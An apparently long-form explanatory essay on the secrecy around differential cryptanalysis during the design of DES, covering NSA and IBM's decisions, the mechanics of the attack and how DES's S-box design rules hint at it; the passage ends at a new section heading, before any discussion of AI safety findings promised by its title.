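# The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis, and what it implies for releasing AI safety findings

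## Ciphers, attacks and the agencies that worked on both

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s and that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. The government published the complete algorithm, but IBM kept the reasons for its design secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA). IBM's designers had shaped DES to resist an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that worked against many ciphers and did not appear in the published literature. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that disclosing the reasons would have revealed the attack, and that the United States would then have lost some of its advantage over other countries in cryptography.

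### Keys, blocks and what it means to break a cipher

A cipher uses a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. Anyone who has the key can turn the ciphertext back. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) compares this to the lock on a front door. Most doors use one of about a dozen popular brands, and householders don't worry that a burglar can recognise the brand. They hide the cut of the key, which is one of perhaps a million. Cryptographers have held to the same division since 1883, when Kerckhoffs laid down the principle that only the key, and not the general system, should count as a secret. Publishing the DES algorithm was therefore no great concession in itself, because a good cipher is supposed to stay secure when its algorithm is known.

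DES is a block cipher, meaning it encrypts a message in fixed-size pieces. It takes in 64 bits (a bit is a 0 or 1), mixes them in 16 rounds using a 56-bit key, and outputs 64 bits. In each round, a calculation combines one half of the block with 48 bits selected from the key, and the result alters the other half. The core of that calculation is eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. After enough rounds, changing one bit of the message or the key changes about half the bits of the output.

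The crudest way to break a cipher is brute force, or trying every possible key. DES has 2^56 keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. A machine that tested a million keys a second would need some 2,300 years to try them all, though a million such machines would need only 20 hours. Each extra bit of key would double the work. People disagreed from the start about how safe this made DES. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) records the estimates from a workshop in August 1976. Officials of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the agency behind the standard, estimated that a brute-force attack would take 17,000 years on their existing machinery. Most participants thought that a special-purpose machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years, but that building the machine would take two to ten years. In 1997, a security company offered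 a prize for finding a DES key, and the contest lasted five months.

A long key is not enough to make a cipher secure. The newspaper-puzzle cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has a 90-bit key by Diffie and Landau's count, far longer than that of DES. It is still easy to solve without trying the keys, because the swap leaves letter frequencies and patterns in place. For example, "bookkeeper" still has three doubled letters in a row after any such swap.

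Most of cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, is a search for shortcuts like this one. Diffie and Landau call a cipher secure when an opponent cannot break it under reasonable circumstances, in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. They admit that "reasonable" is vague, and that cryptographers have looked for an adequate mathematical theory of the subject for centuries without finding one. If nobody can prove in general that a cipher is strong, a designer's expertise consists largely of knowing the attacks it must survive, so the people best placed to build ciphers are those who know how to break them.

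Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. Some require only intercepted ciphertext. A known-plaintext attack also requires some of the matching messages. The sender can easily reveal these by accident. For example, if a company encrypts a press release and publishes it a week later, an eavesdropper who intercepted the encrypted version now has both. During the Second World War, armies forbade their operators to send the same message both encrypted and unencrypted because they did not trust their ciphers to withstand this kind of attack.

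In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have messages of his choice encrypted under the secret key, and then studies the results. To be safe, modern designers generally assume that an opponent can do this. Differential cryptanalysis, in its basic form, is an attack of this type, and Coppersmith stressed how demanding the condition is. A brute-force attacker can try keys on his own computers for as long as he likes, but an attacker who needs chosen plaintext has to get it through the target's machine, which holds the key. Comparing the number of encryptions each attack needs is therefore misleading, even when differential cryptanalysis needs far fewer.

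### IBM, the standards bureau, NSA and GCHQ

According to the NSA's declassified internal history, Lloyds Bank in London approached IBM in 1971 about securing transactions from a cash dispenser. A thief who tapped the line between the dispenser and the bank's computer could record the message that authorised a payment, then resend it until the machine was empty. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed an experimental cipher called Lucifer, and the company set up a group under Walter Tuchman to develop the idea.

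NBS, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wanted a cipher for a different reason. A 1965 law had made it responsible for federal computer standards, and by the early 1970s concern was growing about the personal records those computers held. NBS asked the public for candidate ciphers in May 1973, got little of use, and asked again in August 1974, when IBM submitted its design. NBS had asked NSA to help judge the entries because NSA had the experience with ciphers.

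The NSA has always had two functions, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The better-known one is signals intelligence, which means intercepting other people's communications and breaking any ciphers they use. The other is communications security, which means keeping foreigners from doing the same to the United States. The NSA still describes its mission this way, though it now calls the second function "cybersecurity". GCHQ, its British counterpart, combined the same two jobs. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that GCHQ as a whole was responsible for communications intelligence, while one part of it, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), had the primary task of supplying secure codes to the British government and armed forces.

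Codemaking and codebreaking use the same mathematics, which is often an advantage. When an agency's codebreakers discover a new attack, its codemakers can quietly harden their own equipment against it while foreign equipment stays vulnerable. This works as long as the hardened equipment is also secret. It doesn't work with a public standard, because foreign governments can read the standard, copy it and buy products that contain it. Any strength that NSA helped add to DES to protect American banks would also be available to the people whose messages NSA wanted to read.

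Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, reported that a "miniature debate" seemed to have broken out inside NSA. The codebreaking side wanted a cipher that NSA could solve when foreign countries and companies used it, and the codemaking side wanted any cipher that it certified for Americans to be good. Kahn was writing from outside, but the agency's own history supports his account. One camp worried that a competent standard would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. The other camp could point to the recent discovery that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and its defence contractors. The case for protection won. It rested on an argument that the cryptologist Frank Rowlett had made since the war, that in the long run securing one's own communications matters more than reading the enemy's.

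According to NSA, it worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes and close off every attack except brute force, while pressing IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which allows 256 times fewer keys than 64 bits and 256 times more than 48. The Senate committee, which investigated in 1977 and 1978, gave IBM a larger part in these decisions. It found that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was adequate, but had not tampered with the design. On either account, the remaining weakness was the short key, which favoured whoever could afford the most computers.

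### Why an agency keeps an attack to itself

A fact is defensive knowledge when people use it to make a system safer or harder to attack, and offensive knowledge when they use it to attack or exploit one. The same fact can be both. Differential cryptanalysis relies on the fact that a difference between two messages can spread predictably through a badly built cipher. Knowing this helps designers avoid the flaw and gives codebreakers a starting point.

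A government agency that uses attacks to break other countries' ciphers has a standing reason to keep them secret. Kahn gives the usual argument that if a country reveals how it solved a cipher, others can strengthen theirs, and if it reveals only that it solved one, they may become alarmed and replace it. Ellis, a CESG cryptographer, made the point in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first because their work gains its value by spreading, while a cryptographer's work is worth most when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it.

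Kahn thought that the NSA exaggerated the harm done by disclosure. Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it, and the German navy kept its systems through the war despite repeated suspicions. When two NSA employees defected to Moscow in 1960 and named countries whose codes the agency could read, several of those countries carried on as before. These examples concern rumours and reports about particular ciphers, which an official can talk himself out of believing. A general method of attack published in a journal is harder to dismiss, because any competent cryptographer can try it on his own government's cipher. Kahn's cases are therefore weaker evidence against IBM's decision to stay silent than they might seem.

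### Design, reasons and attack

With a cipher like DES there are three separate things that somebody can publish or withhold:

- The finished design, meaning the algorithm and its tables, which an engineer needs in order to build it.
- The reasons for the design, including the rules that the designers imposed on the tables (the design criteria).
- The attack that the design resists.

The government published the design of DES, but IBM withheld its reasons for the design and its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis. NSA later designed the Skipjack cipher as part of a plan to guarantee the government access to encrypted messages. For six years NSA kept even the algorithm secret, so that nobody could build a version without that access. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES in 2001, came with a mathematical account of its structure. By then, differential cryptanalysis was already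 in the textbooks.

The DES arrangement depended on the attack being harder to infer from the finished S-boxes than from the rules used to design them. An engineer can copy an S-box into a chip without learning what it is for, but a design rule responds to some threat, and a good cryptographer who reads the rule will ask what the threat was. Coppersmith acknowledges that outsiders reverse-engineered several of the DES rules before he published them. But that took effort, and someone who has a rule without its explanation still has to work out the attack.

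Because the reasons were withheld, the cipher's users could check that a product followed the standard, but they could not check whether the standard itself was any good, at least not in the way its designers could. Diffie and Landau recall that DES came with no mathematical theory of its tables and that the public then knew of no significant attack to test it against, so attempts to prove it secure came down to "vague generalities". Many critics suspected that the secrecy hid a trap door, a deliberate weakness that only NSA could use.

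### Timeline, 1970 to 1997

The dates below cover IBM and NSA's secrecy about differential cryptanalysis and GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography. In public-key cryptography, which Ellis and his colleagues called non-secret encryption, one key can be public while a different, private key decrypts. The British dates up to 1974 come from Ellis, and the date of GCHQ's disclosure comes from *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998). Most of the dates for differential cryptanalysis come from Coppersmith.

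| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1970 | Ellis shows, in a secret CESG report, that non-secret encryption is possible in principle |
| May 1973 | NBS makes its first public request for a standard cipher |
| November 1973 | Clifford Cocks of CESG finds a practical method |
| January 1974 | Malcolm Williamson of CESG writes up a second method |
| 1974 | The IBM team knows of differential cryptanalysis; NBS repeats its request in August, and IBM submits its cipher |
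| 1976 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish the idea of public-key cryptography |
| 1977 | DES becomes a federal standard; Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman circulate a practical public-key method |
| 1988 | Eli Biham and Shamir begin their work on differential cryptanalysis |
| 1990 | Sean Murphy publishes the method in an attack on another cipher, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon follow |
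| May 1994 | Coppersmith publishes the DES design criteria |
| December 1997 | GCHQ discloses its work on public-key cryptography |

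## How differential cryptanalysis works

In differential cryptanalysis, which IBM's designers knew as the "T attack", the attacker chooses two messages that differ in a particular way, gets both ciphertexts under the same secret key, and studies how the ciphertexts differ. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, gave the method its public name because it follows a difference as it changes from round to round. Some differences change in a partly predictable way as they pass through DES, and an attacker who can predict those changes almost to the last round can work out bits of the key.

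### Inside one round

DES splits the 64-bit block into a left half and a right half of 32 bits each. In every round, a function that cryptographers write as F acts on the right half in four steps:

1. F expands the 32 bits to 48 by using half of them twice. This gives eight groups of six bits, and neighbouring groups share two bits.
2. F combines these 48 bits with 48 bits of the key by XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.
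3. Each group of six bits goes into its own S-box, and the eight S-boxes together put out 32 bits.
4. The permutation P, a fixed rearrangement, moves these 32 bits to new positions, so that the bits from one S-box reach several others in the next round.

DES then XORs the output of F with the left half, and the halves change places:

new left half = old right half

new right half = old left half XOR F(old right half, round key)

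Each of the 16 rounds uses a different selection of key bits, and each key bit is used in about 14 rounds. Someone who has the key can reverse the process, because XORing with the same bits twice restores the original. As Coppersmith points out, decryption would work with any function in place of F, so the choice of F matters only for security. DES also rearranges the 64 bits before the first round and reverses this after the last, but the rearrangement is public, so anyone can undo it.

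### Why the key drops out

An attacker who tries to follow one known message through the rounds soon becomes "hopelessly entangled", in Coppersmith's words, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. With two messages he can avoid much of this. Let a and b be the six bits that the two messages bring to the same S-box, and let k be the six key bits there. The S-box receives a XOR k for one message and b XOR k for the other. The attacker knows neither value, but he can calculate the difference between them:

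(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The key cancels out, because k XOR k is always zero. For example, if a is 000001 and b is 110101, the two inputs to the S-box differ by 110100 whatever the key is.

A known difference also stays known through the other simple steps in the round. Expansion only copies bits and P only moves them, so they do the same to differences. When DES XORs the output of F with the left half, their differences combine by XOR too. Only the S-boxes can turn a known difference into an unknown one, because they are the only part of DES that isn't linear. No S-box output is just an XOR of some of the input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, an attacker could follow every difference with certainty and the cipher would be trivial to break.

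### What an S-box does to a difference

The table below gives S-box 1. The four middle bits of the six-bit input select the row, the two outer bits select the column, and the entry is the output, written as a number from 0 to 15.

| Middle bits | Outer bits 00 | Outer bits 01 | Outer bits 10 | Outer bits 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 0001 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| 0010 | 13 | 7 | 14 | 8 |
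| 0011 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0100 | 2 | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| 0101 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0110 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 0111 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 1000 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1001 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| 1010 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 1011 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| 1100 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 1101 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1111 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 13 |

The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs that differ by 110100. There are 16 conceivable output differences, so if the S-box spread the pairs evenly, each output difference would occur for two of them. In fact only eight output differences occur at all, and 0010 occurs for eight of the 32 pairs:

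| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

An attacker who knows that the inputs differ by 110100 can therefore guess that the outputs differ by 0010 and be right a quarter of the time. Output differences are unevenly distributed to some degree in every DES S-box. Biham and Shamir found that between 68.5% and 80.4% of the combinations of input and output difference are possible, depending on the S-box.

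Anyone could have drawn up these tables once the government had published DES, but it was harder to realise that they were worth making. Each S-box needs only 64 × 64 comparisons, which was little work for a 1970s computer.

### From a difference to key bits

The unevenness also helps an attacker narrow down the key. If the attacker knows both the input difference and the output difference, only a few pairs of inputs could have produced them, and each pair implies a particular key.

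Biham and Shamir give an example with S-box 1. Suppose the values for the two messages are 000001 and 110101 before they are XORed with the key, and the S-box outputs differ by 1101. The S-box inputs differ by 110100, and four pairs of inputs with that difference produce an output difference of 1101. Either member of a pair could belong to the first message, so that message has eight possible inputs. XORing each of these with 000001 reduces the possible values of the six key bits from 64 to eight: 000111, 010001, 010111, 011101, 100011, 100101, 101001 and 110011.

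The attacker takes another pair of messages, which bring 100001 and 010101 to the S-box and produce an output difference of 0011. The same calculation gives six candidates: 000000, 010100, 010111, 100000, 100011 and 110100. The real key must be in both lists, so it is either 010111 or 100011.

We can check one of these against the table. With the key 100011, the messages in the original pair enter the S-box as 100010 and 010110. The table gives 1 and 12 for these, or 0001 and 1100 in binary, which differ by 1101. The key 010111 swaps the two inputs, so the output difference is the same. No pair with an input difference of 110100 can distinguish the two keys, but a pair with another input difference may.

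In the full cipher, the attacker makes this calculation in the last round. The ciphertext contains the half-block that went into F in that round, so he knows what each message contributed to the input of each S-box. To find the output difference of F, he also needs the difference between the two left halves entering the round. He can't see those halves in the ciphertext because DES has XORed them with the output of F, so he has to predict their difference, across many rounds, from the messages he chose.

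### Following a difference through many rounds

The prediction is called a characteristic, which is a path of differences through the rounds with a probability attached. The best-known characteristic for DES starts with two messages whose right halves are identical and whose left halves differ by 19600000. This number is in hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits, and five of the 32 bits are 1.

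In the first round, F receives the same input for both messages, so it gives the same output. The halves then swap, so the left halves are now always identical and the right halves always differ by 19600000.

In the next round F receives two different inputs, and the attacker hopes that F will still produce the same output for both. If it does, the halves change places again and the pair is back where it started, with identical right halves and left halves that differ by 19600000, so the process can repeat.

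How likely is that? After expansion, the five differing bits reach only S-boxes 1, 2 and 3. The other five S-boxes receive identical inputs and must give identical outputs. Coppersmith gives the chances for the three that matter:

| S-box | Input difference | Chance that the outputs are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000011 | 7/32 |
| 2 | 110010 | 4/32 |
| 3 | 101100 | 5/32 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. The design rules for DES lowered this probability, partly by ensuring that F can cancel a difference only if the difference reaches at least three neighbouring S-boxes.

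The difference follows the path with a probability of 1 in 234 in every second round, and with certainty in the rounds between. A 13-round path has six of the 1-in-234 rounds and seven certain ones, so its overall probability is about (1/234)^6, or 2^-47.2.

### Telling right pairs from wrong ones

Cryptographers call a pair that follows the whole path a right pair, and any other pair a wrong one. The attacker can't see the differences in the middle of the cipher, so he can't be sure which pairs are right. He can throw out many wrong pairs because their ciphertexts differ in a way that the path rules out, but some remain.

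The attacker can still find the key by counting how often each candidate value comes up. The key calculation for a right pair always includes the true key bits among its candidates, along with some false ones. For a wrong pair, the predicted difference did not occur, so the candidates are more or less random. Over many pairs, the true value should come up most often.

Biham and Shamir tried this on DES reduced to eight rounds. They used 150,000 pairs to look for 18 bits of the last round key, which have about 262,000 (2^18) possible values. Their path had a probability of about 1 in 5,243, so about 29 of the pairs should be right pairs. A typical wrong value came up about 24 times by chance, and the true value came up about 53 times. The program then recovered the rest of the key. It took less than two minutes on a personal computer and succeeded in 95% of trials.

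The gap between 24 and 53 depends on the probability of the path. If the path were much less likely, the right pairs would be indistinguishable from the noise, or the attacker would need to count so many key bits at once that he ran out of memory. An attack on 15 rounds by this method needed up to 2^42 counters. For the full cipher, Biham and Shamir therefore tested keys directly instead of counting. Each surviving pair yields a short list of complete 56-bit keys, which the attacker tests immediately by encrypting a message whose ciphertext he already has. This uses very little memory, and he finds the key as soon as he reaches a right pair.

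### Reaching all 16 rounds

A path through 13 rounds leaves three rounds of DES uncovered. Extending it to 15 would add a seventh round that reduces the path's probability, bringing it down to 2^-55.1. The attacker would then need about 2^57 pairs, and encrypting those would take longer than trying all 2^56 keys. Biham and Shamir instead ran the 13-round path from round 2 to round 14 and handled the rounds on either side by other means.

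The final rounds are easier to handle. When a right pair leaves round 14, the half-blocks about to enter F still differ by 19600000. DES passes that half unchanged through round 15 to become the left half for round 16. This is the difference the attacker needs for the key calculation, so he doesn't have to predict what F does in round 15.

Round 1 is harder, because the attacker needs the pair to come out of it with exactly the right difference. He gives the two right halves a difference of 19600000, which affects only S-boxes 1, 2 and 3 and therefore only 12 bits of the output of F. How those bits change depends on the key, which he doesn't know, but there are only 2^12, or 4,096, possibilities. So he encrypts messages in batches of 8,192. In each batch, he combines each of the two right halves with 4,096 left halves, one for every setting of the 12 bits.

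Pairing every message in one group with every message in the other gives 2^24 (nearly 17 million) pairs. In exactly 4,096 of them, the difference in the left halves cancels the change that F makes, and the pair enters round 2 as the path requires. The attacker doesn't know which pairs these are. But in a right pair, 20 particular bits of the two ciphertexts must agree, because they come from S-boxes that the difference doesn't reach in round 15. The attacker sorts the ciphertexts by those bits to find the pairs that agree, about 16 per batch, then checks them against the difference tables, which leaves about one.

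As described so far, each batch yields one useful pair for every two messages. Biham and Shamir doubled the yield by adding a second difference, 1B600000, to the same batches. It follows the same kind of path with the same probability. The attack then needs roughly one message for each useful pair, and about 2^47.2 useful pairs to expect one that follows the path, so it needs about 2^47.2 chosen messages, or 1.6 × 10^14. The book rounds this to 2^47. With that many messages, the chance of getting at least one pair that follows the path is about 58%.

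### Why it was impractical against DES

Biham and Shamir calculated what an attacker needs to break versions of DES with different numbers of rounds. The last column is for an attacker who can't choose the messages and has to use the ones he knows.

| Rounds | Chosen messages | Known messages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2^8 (about 250) | 2^36 |
| 8 | 2^14 (about 16,000) | 2^38 |
| 10 | 2^24 (about 17 million) | 2^43 |
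| 12 | 2^31 (about 2 billion) | 2^47 |
| 14 | 2^39 (about 550 billion) | 2^51 |
| 16 | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 2^55 |

From ten rounds on, every two extra rounds multiply the number of chosen messages by about 234, because the path has to get through one more round where it usually fails. At 16 rounds the attacker needs more than 10^15 bytes of chosen text, all encrypted on a machine that holds the secret key. At a million blocks a second, this would take about five years, which is why Coppersmith called the attack infeasible. The calculation afterwards is much smaller, equivalent to about 2^37 encryptions, and the attacker can do it on his own computers.

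In the known-message version, the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages, but relies on pairs with the right differences occurring by chance. A large enough collection of random messages contains pairs with every possible difference, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages. Attacking full DES this way takes about 2^55 messages, half the number of possible keys, so the attacker would do better to try the keys.

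Biham and Shamir found some features that made the attack more troubling than its size suggests. Changing the key frequently doesn't stop it, because a right pair reveals whichever key was in use when the target encrypted it. An attacker can also stop early and accept a smaller chance of success. With 2^40 chosen messages, which the same machine could encrypt in about 13 days at a million blocks a second, he has roughly a 1% chance of finding a key. They were thinking of a bank, where one forged transfer might be worth millions. But an attacker who could get a bank's cipher machine to encrypt a trillion of his own messages unnoticed could probably steal from the bank in easier ways.

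The 2^47 figure is an average over keys, and it is somewhat too low for an attack on a single key. The 1 in 234 chance of the path surviving each of its six uncertain rounds is also an average. The chance is about 1 in 146 or 1 in 585, depending on two bits of the key. A key that is favourable in three of these rounds and unfavourable in the other three gives the whole path a probability of about 2^-49.2, roughly a quarter of the average. Courtois (2005), in *The Best Differential Characteristics and Subtleties of the Biham-Shamir Attacks on DES*, calculated that a typical fixed key takes about 2^48.34 chosen messages, two and a half times the original claim, though the attack is impractical at either figure. He found that 2^47 is correct if the key changes often during the attack, so DES is slightly easier to break with a changing key than with a fixed one.

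### Why the method is general

Very little in the argument is specific to DES. The cipher must be built from repeated rounds, it must mix in the key by an operation that cancels when the attacker compares two messages, and some differences must pass through it more readily than others. The attacker can look for such differences using only the published algorithm. According to Biham and Shamir, the open literature contained very few methods that worked against so wide a range of designs. They applied theirs to several other ciphers and to hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short value of fixed length.

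Extra rounds help against the attack, but how many a cipher needs depends on its best characteristic, which is difficult to find. Biham and Shamir found theirs by hand, then wrote a program to search for better ones. They believed they had the best one for DES but had no proof. Courtois reported that a different characteristic, already published by the cryptographer Knudsen, has a higher probability over many rounds. The Biham–Shamir attack is still the best on average, because it can use two differences at once. But a search that misses a characteristic can make a cipher look safer than it is, so designers need rules for the S-boxes and the permutation that keep the probability of every characteristic low, including those they haven't thought of.

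## How DES was hardened, and what its design rules gave away

Coppersmith published eight rules for the S-boxes and three for the permutation P. These rules restrict the table entries but don't fully determine them. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) reproduces NSA comments saying that the designers generated S-boxes at random and then tested them against the criteria. Tuchman told the same workshop, which NBS held in September 1976, that IBM had a large set of good S-boxes and chose those that needed the smallest circuits.

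### The eleven rules

Most of the rules depend on how neighbouring S-boxes share message bits. Six message bits enter each S-box. It shares the first two with the S-box on its left and the last two with the one on its right, so only the middle two go to that S-box alone. The eight S-boxes form a ring, so S-box 8 is next to S-box 1.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| S-1 | Each S-box turns six bits into four. |
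| S-2 | No output bit is close to being an XOR of some of the input bits. |
| S-3 | If the two outer input bits stay fixed, the 16 settings of the other four give each possible output exactly once. |
| S-4 | If two inputs differ in one bit, their outputs differ in at least two. |
| S-5 | If two inputs differ in exactly the two central bits (001100), their outputs differ in at least two. |
| S-6 | If two inputs differ in both of the first two bits and neither of the last two (11xy00), their outputs are not identical. |
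| S-7 | For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs give the same output difference. |
| S-8 | When a difference enters three neighbouring S-boxes, the chance that all three outputs are identical is as small as the designers can make it. |
| P-1 | Two of an S-box's four output bits go to central positions in the next round, and two go to shared positions. |
| P-2 | The four output bits reach six different S-boxes, and no two reach the same one. |
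| P-3 | If an output bit of one S-box goes to a central position of another, no output bit of the other goes back to a central position of the first. |

S-1 is an engineering limit, because an S-box with six input bits and four output bits was the largest that let all of DES fit on a single chip in 1974.

S-2 guards against linearity. For any output bit and any group of input bits, the output bit should equal the XOR of the group for about half of the 64 inputs. If the two agreed for nearly all inputs, or for nearly none, an attacker could replace part of the S-box with a simple formula. S-3 makes every output equally common and ensures that two inputs with the same outer bits never give the same output.

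Rules S-4 to S-8 are all about pairs of inputs. For example, S-box 1 turns 000000 into 1110 and 000010 into 0100, so changing one input bit changes two output bits, the fewest that S-4 allows. In the same S-box, eight of the pairs whose inputs differ by 110100 have outputs that differ by 0010, and eight is the most that S-7 allows.

### Counting active S-boxes

Coppersmith calls an S-box active in a round if the two messages give it different inputs. The attacker has to guess the output difference only at active S-boxes, and S-7 means that he guesses right at most 8 times in 32, or a quarter of the time. A characteristic that passes through n active S-boxes therefore has a probability of at most (1/4)^n. This treats the guesses as independent, which they aren't quite, but Coppersmith judged that the error made no material difference.

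The other rules raise n because of how DES combines its halves. Any bit that differs in the output of F must also differ in the input to F either one round earlier or one round later. A difference that comes out of an S-box therefore either cancels an existing difference or starts a new one, and both cases imply an active S-box in a neighbouring round.

Suppose only one S-box is active in a round. Its input difference can't be in the bits it shares with its neighbours, or they would be active too, so it must be 001000, 000100 or 001100. S-4 covers the first two and S-5 covers the last, so at least two output bits differ. By P-2 those bits go to different S-boxes, which makes at least two S-boxes active in the rounds before and after. P-3 also rules out a path with exactly one active S-box in every round, because that would need two S-boxes that feed each other's central positions.

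Now suppose that two neighbouring S-boxes are active, and that the attacker wants both to give identical outputs to stop the difference there. The first two bits of the left-hand S-box do not differ, because its other neighbour is inactive. By S-3, its outputs can be identical only if its last bit differs. By the same argument, the first bit of the right-hand S-box must differ. The last bit of the left-hand S-box is also the second bit of the right-hand one, so the right-hand S-box receives a difference of the form 11xy00. S-6 guarantees that its outputs are then not identical, so the difference always spreads.

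Coppersmith used these and similar arguments to derive an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes a round, leaving aside one pattern with three. Over 12 rounds, that gives about 19 active S-boxes and a path probability of at most about 2^-38. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a path with a probability of 2^-38 would be far better for the attacker than the one Biham and Shamir used. The rules exclude very bad designs, but the strength of DES also depends on the particular numbers in its tables.

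### The pattern with three S-boxes

With three neighbouring S-boxes active, the difference can disappear from the output of F. The argument used for two S-boxes fixes eight of the 14 input bits involved and leaves six free:

| Position | Form of the input difference | Difference in the best characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 00cd11 | 000011 |
| Middle | 11gh10 | 110010 |
| Right | 10km00 | 101100 |

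This allows three active S-boxes in one round and none in the next, an average of 1.5 per round. The 19600000 characteristic follows this pattern, which the designers recognised as the attacker's best option.

Under S-7 alone, each of the three S-boxes could cancel its difference a quarter of the time, so all three could do so once in 64 tries. IBM added S-8 to lower this. For each of the eight possible positions, the designers took the difference most favourable to the attacker and multiplied the three S-boxes' probabilities. They then arranged the S-boxes to make the largest of the eight products as small as they could, which was 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. This reduction compounds over a 13-round characteristic. At 1 in 64, the whole characteristic would have a probability of 2^-36, about 2,400 times its actual probability.

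### From the rules to the attack

How much would a good cryptographer in 1977 have learned from reading design rules S-4 to S-8 alongside the published standard, with no explanation?

He would first notice that all five rules compare two inputs, although a cipher handles one message at a time. He could have explained S-4 as ordinary design, since designers want a small change in the message to alter the whole ciphertext, and making each changed bit change two others is an obvious way to do that.

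S-5 is stranger because it singles out one of the 15 ways two six-bit inputs can differ in two bits. Because of DES's wiring, that difference, 001100, is the only two-bit difference that can enter one S-box without reaching its neighbours. The designers must have been counting how many S-boxes a difference affects.

S-6 is hard to explain as just a way to spread changes, because it requires only that the two outputs not be identical, while S-4 and S-5 require them to differ in at least two bits. Our reader would ask what happens when the outputs are identical, and could work out the answer from the standard. If F gives the same output for both messages, the difference between them passes to the next round unaltered. So the designers were worried about a difference that survives in a predictable form.

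A reader can work out from rule S-7 what kind of attacker the designers had in mind. The rule says that, of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, at most eight may produce the same output difference. There is little reason to set such a limit unless an attacker gains by guessing the output difference. He must know how the two inputs differ but not what they are, since otherwise he could look up the outputs. Someone who chose both messages but doesn't have the key is in that position, because the key cancels out of the difference between the inputs, as one line of algebra shows. To check that DES obeys S-7, the reader also has to list the output differences for every input difference, and that list is the attacker's main tool.

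A reader could learn where to start from design rule S-8. Coppersmith's full statement of the rule gives the three forms of input difference, sets the output differences to zero and multiplies the probabilities. Each of the eight S-boxes has four possible differences in each of the three positions, which makes 96 cases. Each case needs 32 comparisons, so the reader could do the whole search by hand in a few days. He would find the input difference 19600000 (in hexadecimal) and, using the DES standard, see that the pattern repeats every two rounds.

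The rules don't include a way to get the key, but the reader could have worked towards one by using his list of output differences in reverse. He would have needed to separate right pairs from wrong ones, and he probably couldn't have broken full DES for some time. Biham and Shamir published their method before they found the refinements that extended it to all 16 rounds. A reader who got only as far as eight rounds would still have had a method to try on other people's ciphers.

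The attack is easier to reconstruct from the rules for someone who already knows it, but each step is short, and most of the reasoning relies on the last two rules. S-8 reveals the most, because it contains the idea of S-7 and also shows the best place to attack DES. Removing S-8 alone would not have kept the secret, because S-7 is enough to suggest the general method, and Biham and Shamir later found their characteristic by hand.

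### Why the tables gave away less

To find these rules in the published S-boxes, an outsider had to know which properties of the tables mattered. Lexar, a company that planned to use DES for large money transfers, studied the S-boxes in detail and found plenty of structure. It reported, for example, that S-box 4 was 75% redundant. It also found that the four rows of S-box 1 were all even permutations, while those of S-boxes 2, 3 and 4 were all odd. In the comments that Branstad and colleagues reproduce, NSA called these structures interesting and said it had found no weakness resulting from them. It attributed some of the structure to the design criteria, and suggested that the rest might come from the chip layout or quirks in a computer program.

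*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* quotes Lexar's warning that people tend to find apparent structure in random data. The company was still sure that some structures in DES had been inserted to strengthen it "against certain types of attack", while others seemed to weaken it.

Some of the rules are also much easier to detect than others. In a random S-box, each of the 32 pairs that differ by 001100 has an 11 in 16 chance of giving outputs that differ in at least two bits. The chance that all 32 do so is about 1 in 160,000, so when all eight S-boxes pass, an analyst can be certain that the designers intended it. But roughly nine random S-boxes in ten would satisfy S-7 by luck. For a given input difference, a random S-box gives any particular output difference for two pairs on average, and for nine or more only about once in 9,000 cases, while an S-box has only 1,008 combinations of nonzero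 input difference and output difference. An analyst who checked S-7 would therefore have had no reason to think it was a rule. S-8 is even harder to detect, because 35/8192 doesn't look small to someone who doesn't know what it measures.

So the two rules that explain the attack best were also the hardest to recover from the tables.

### What Stanford and Lexar found

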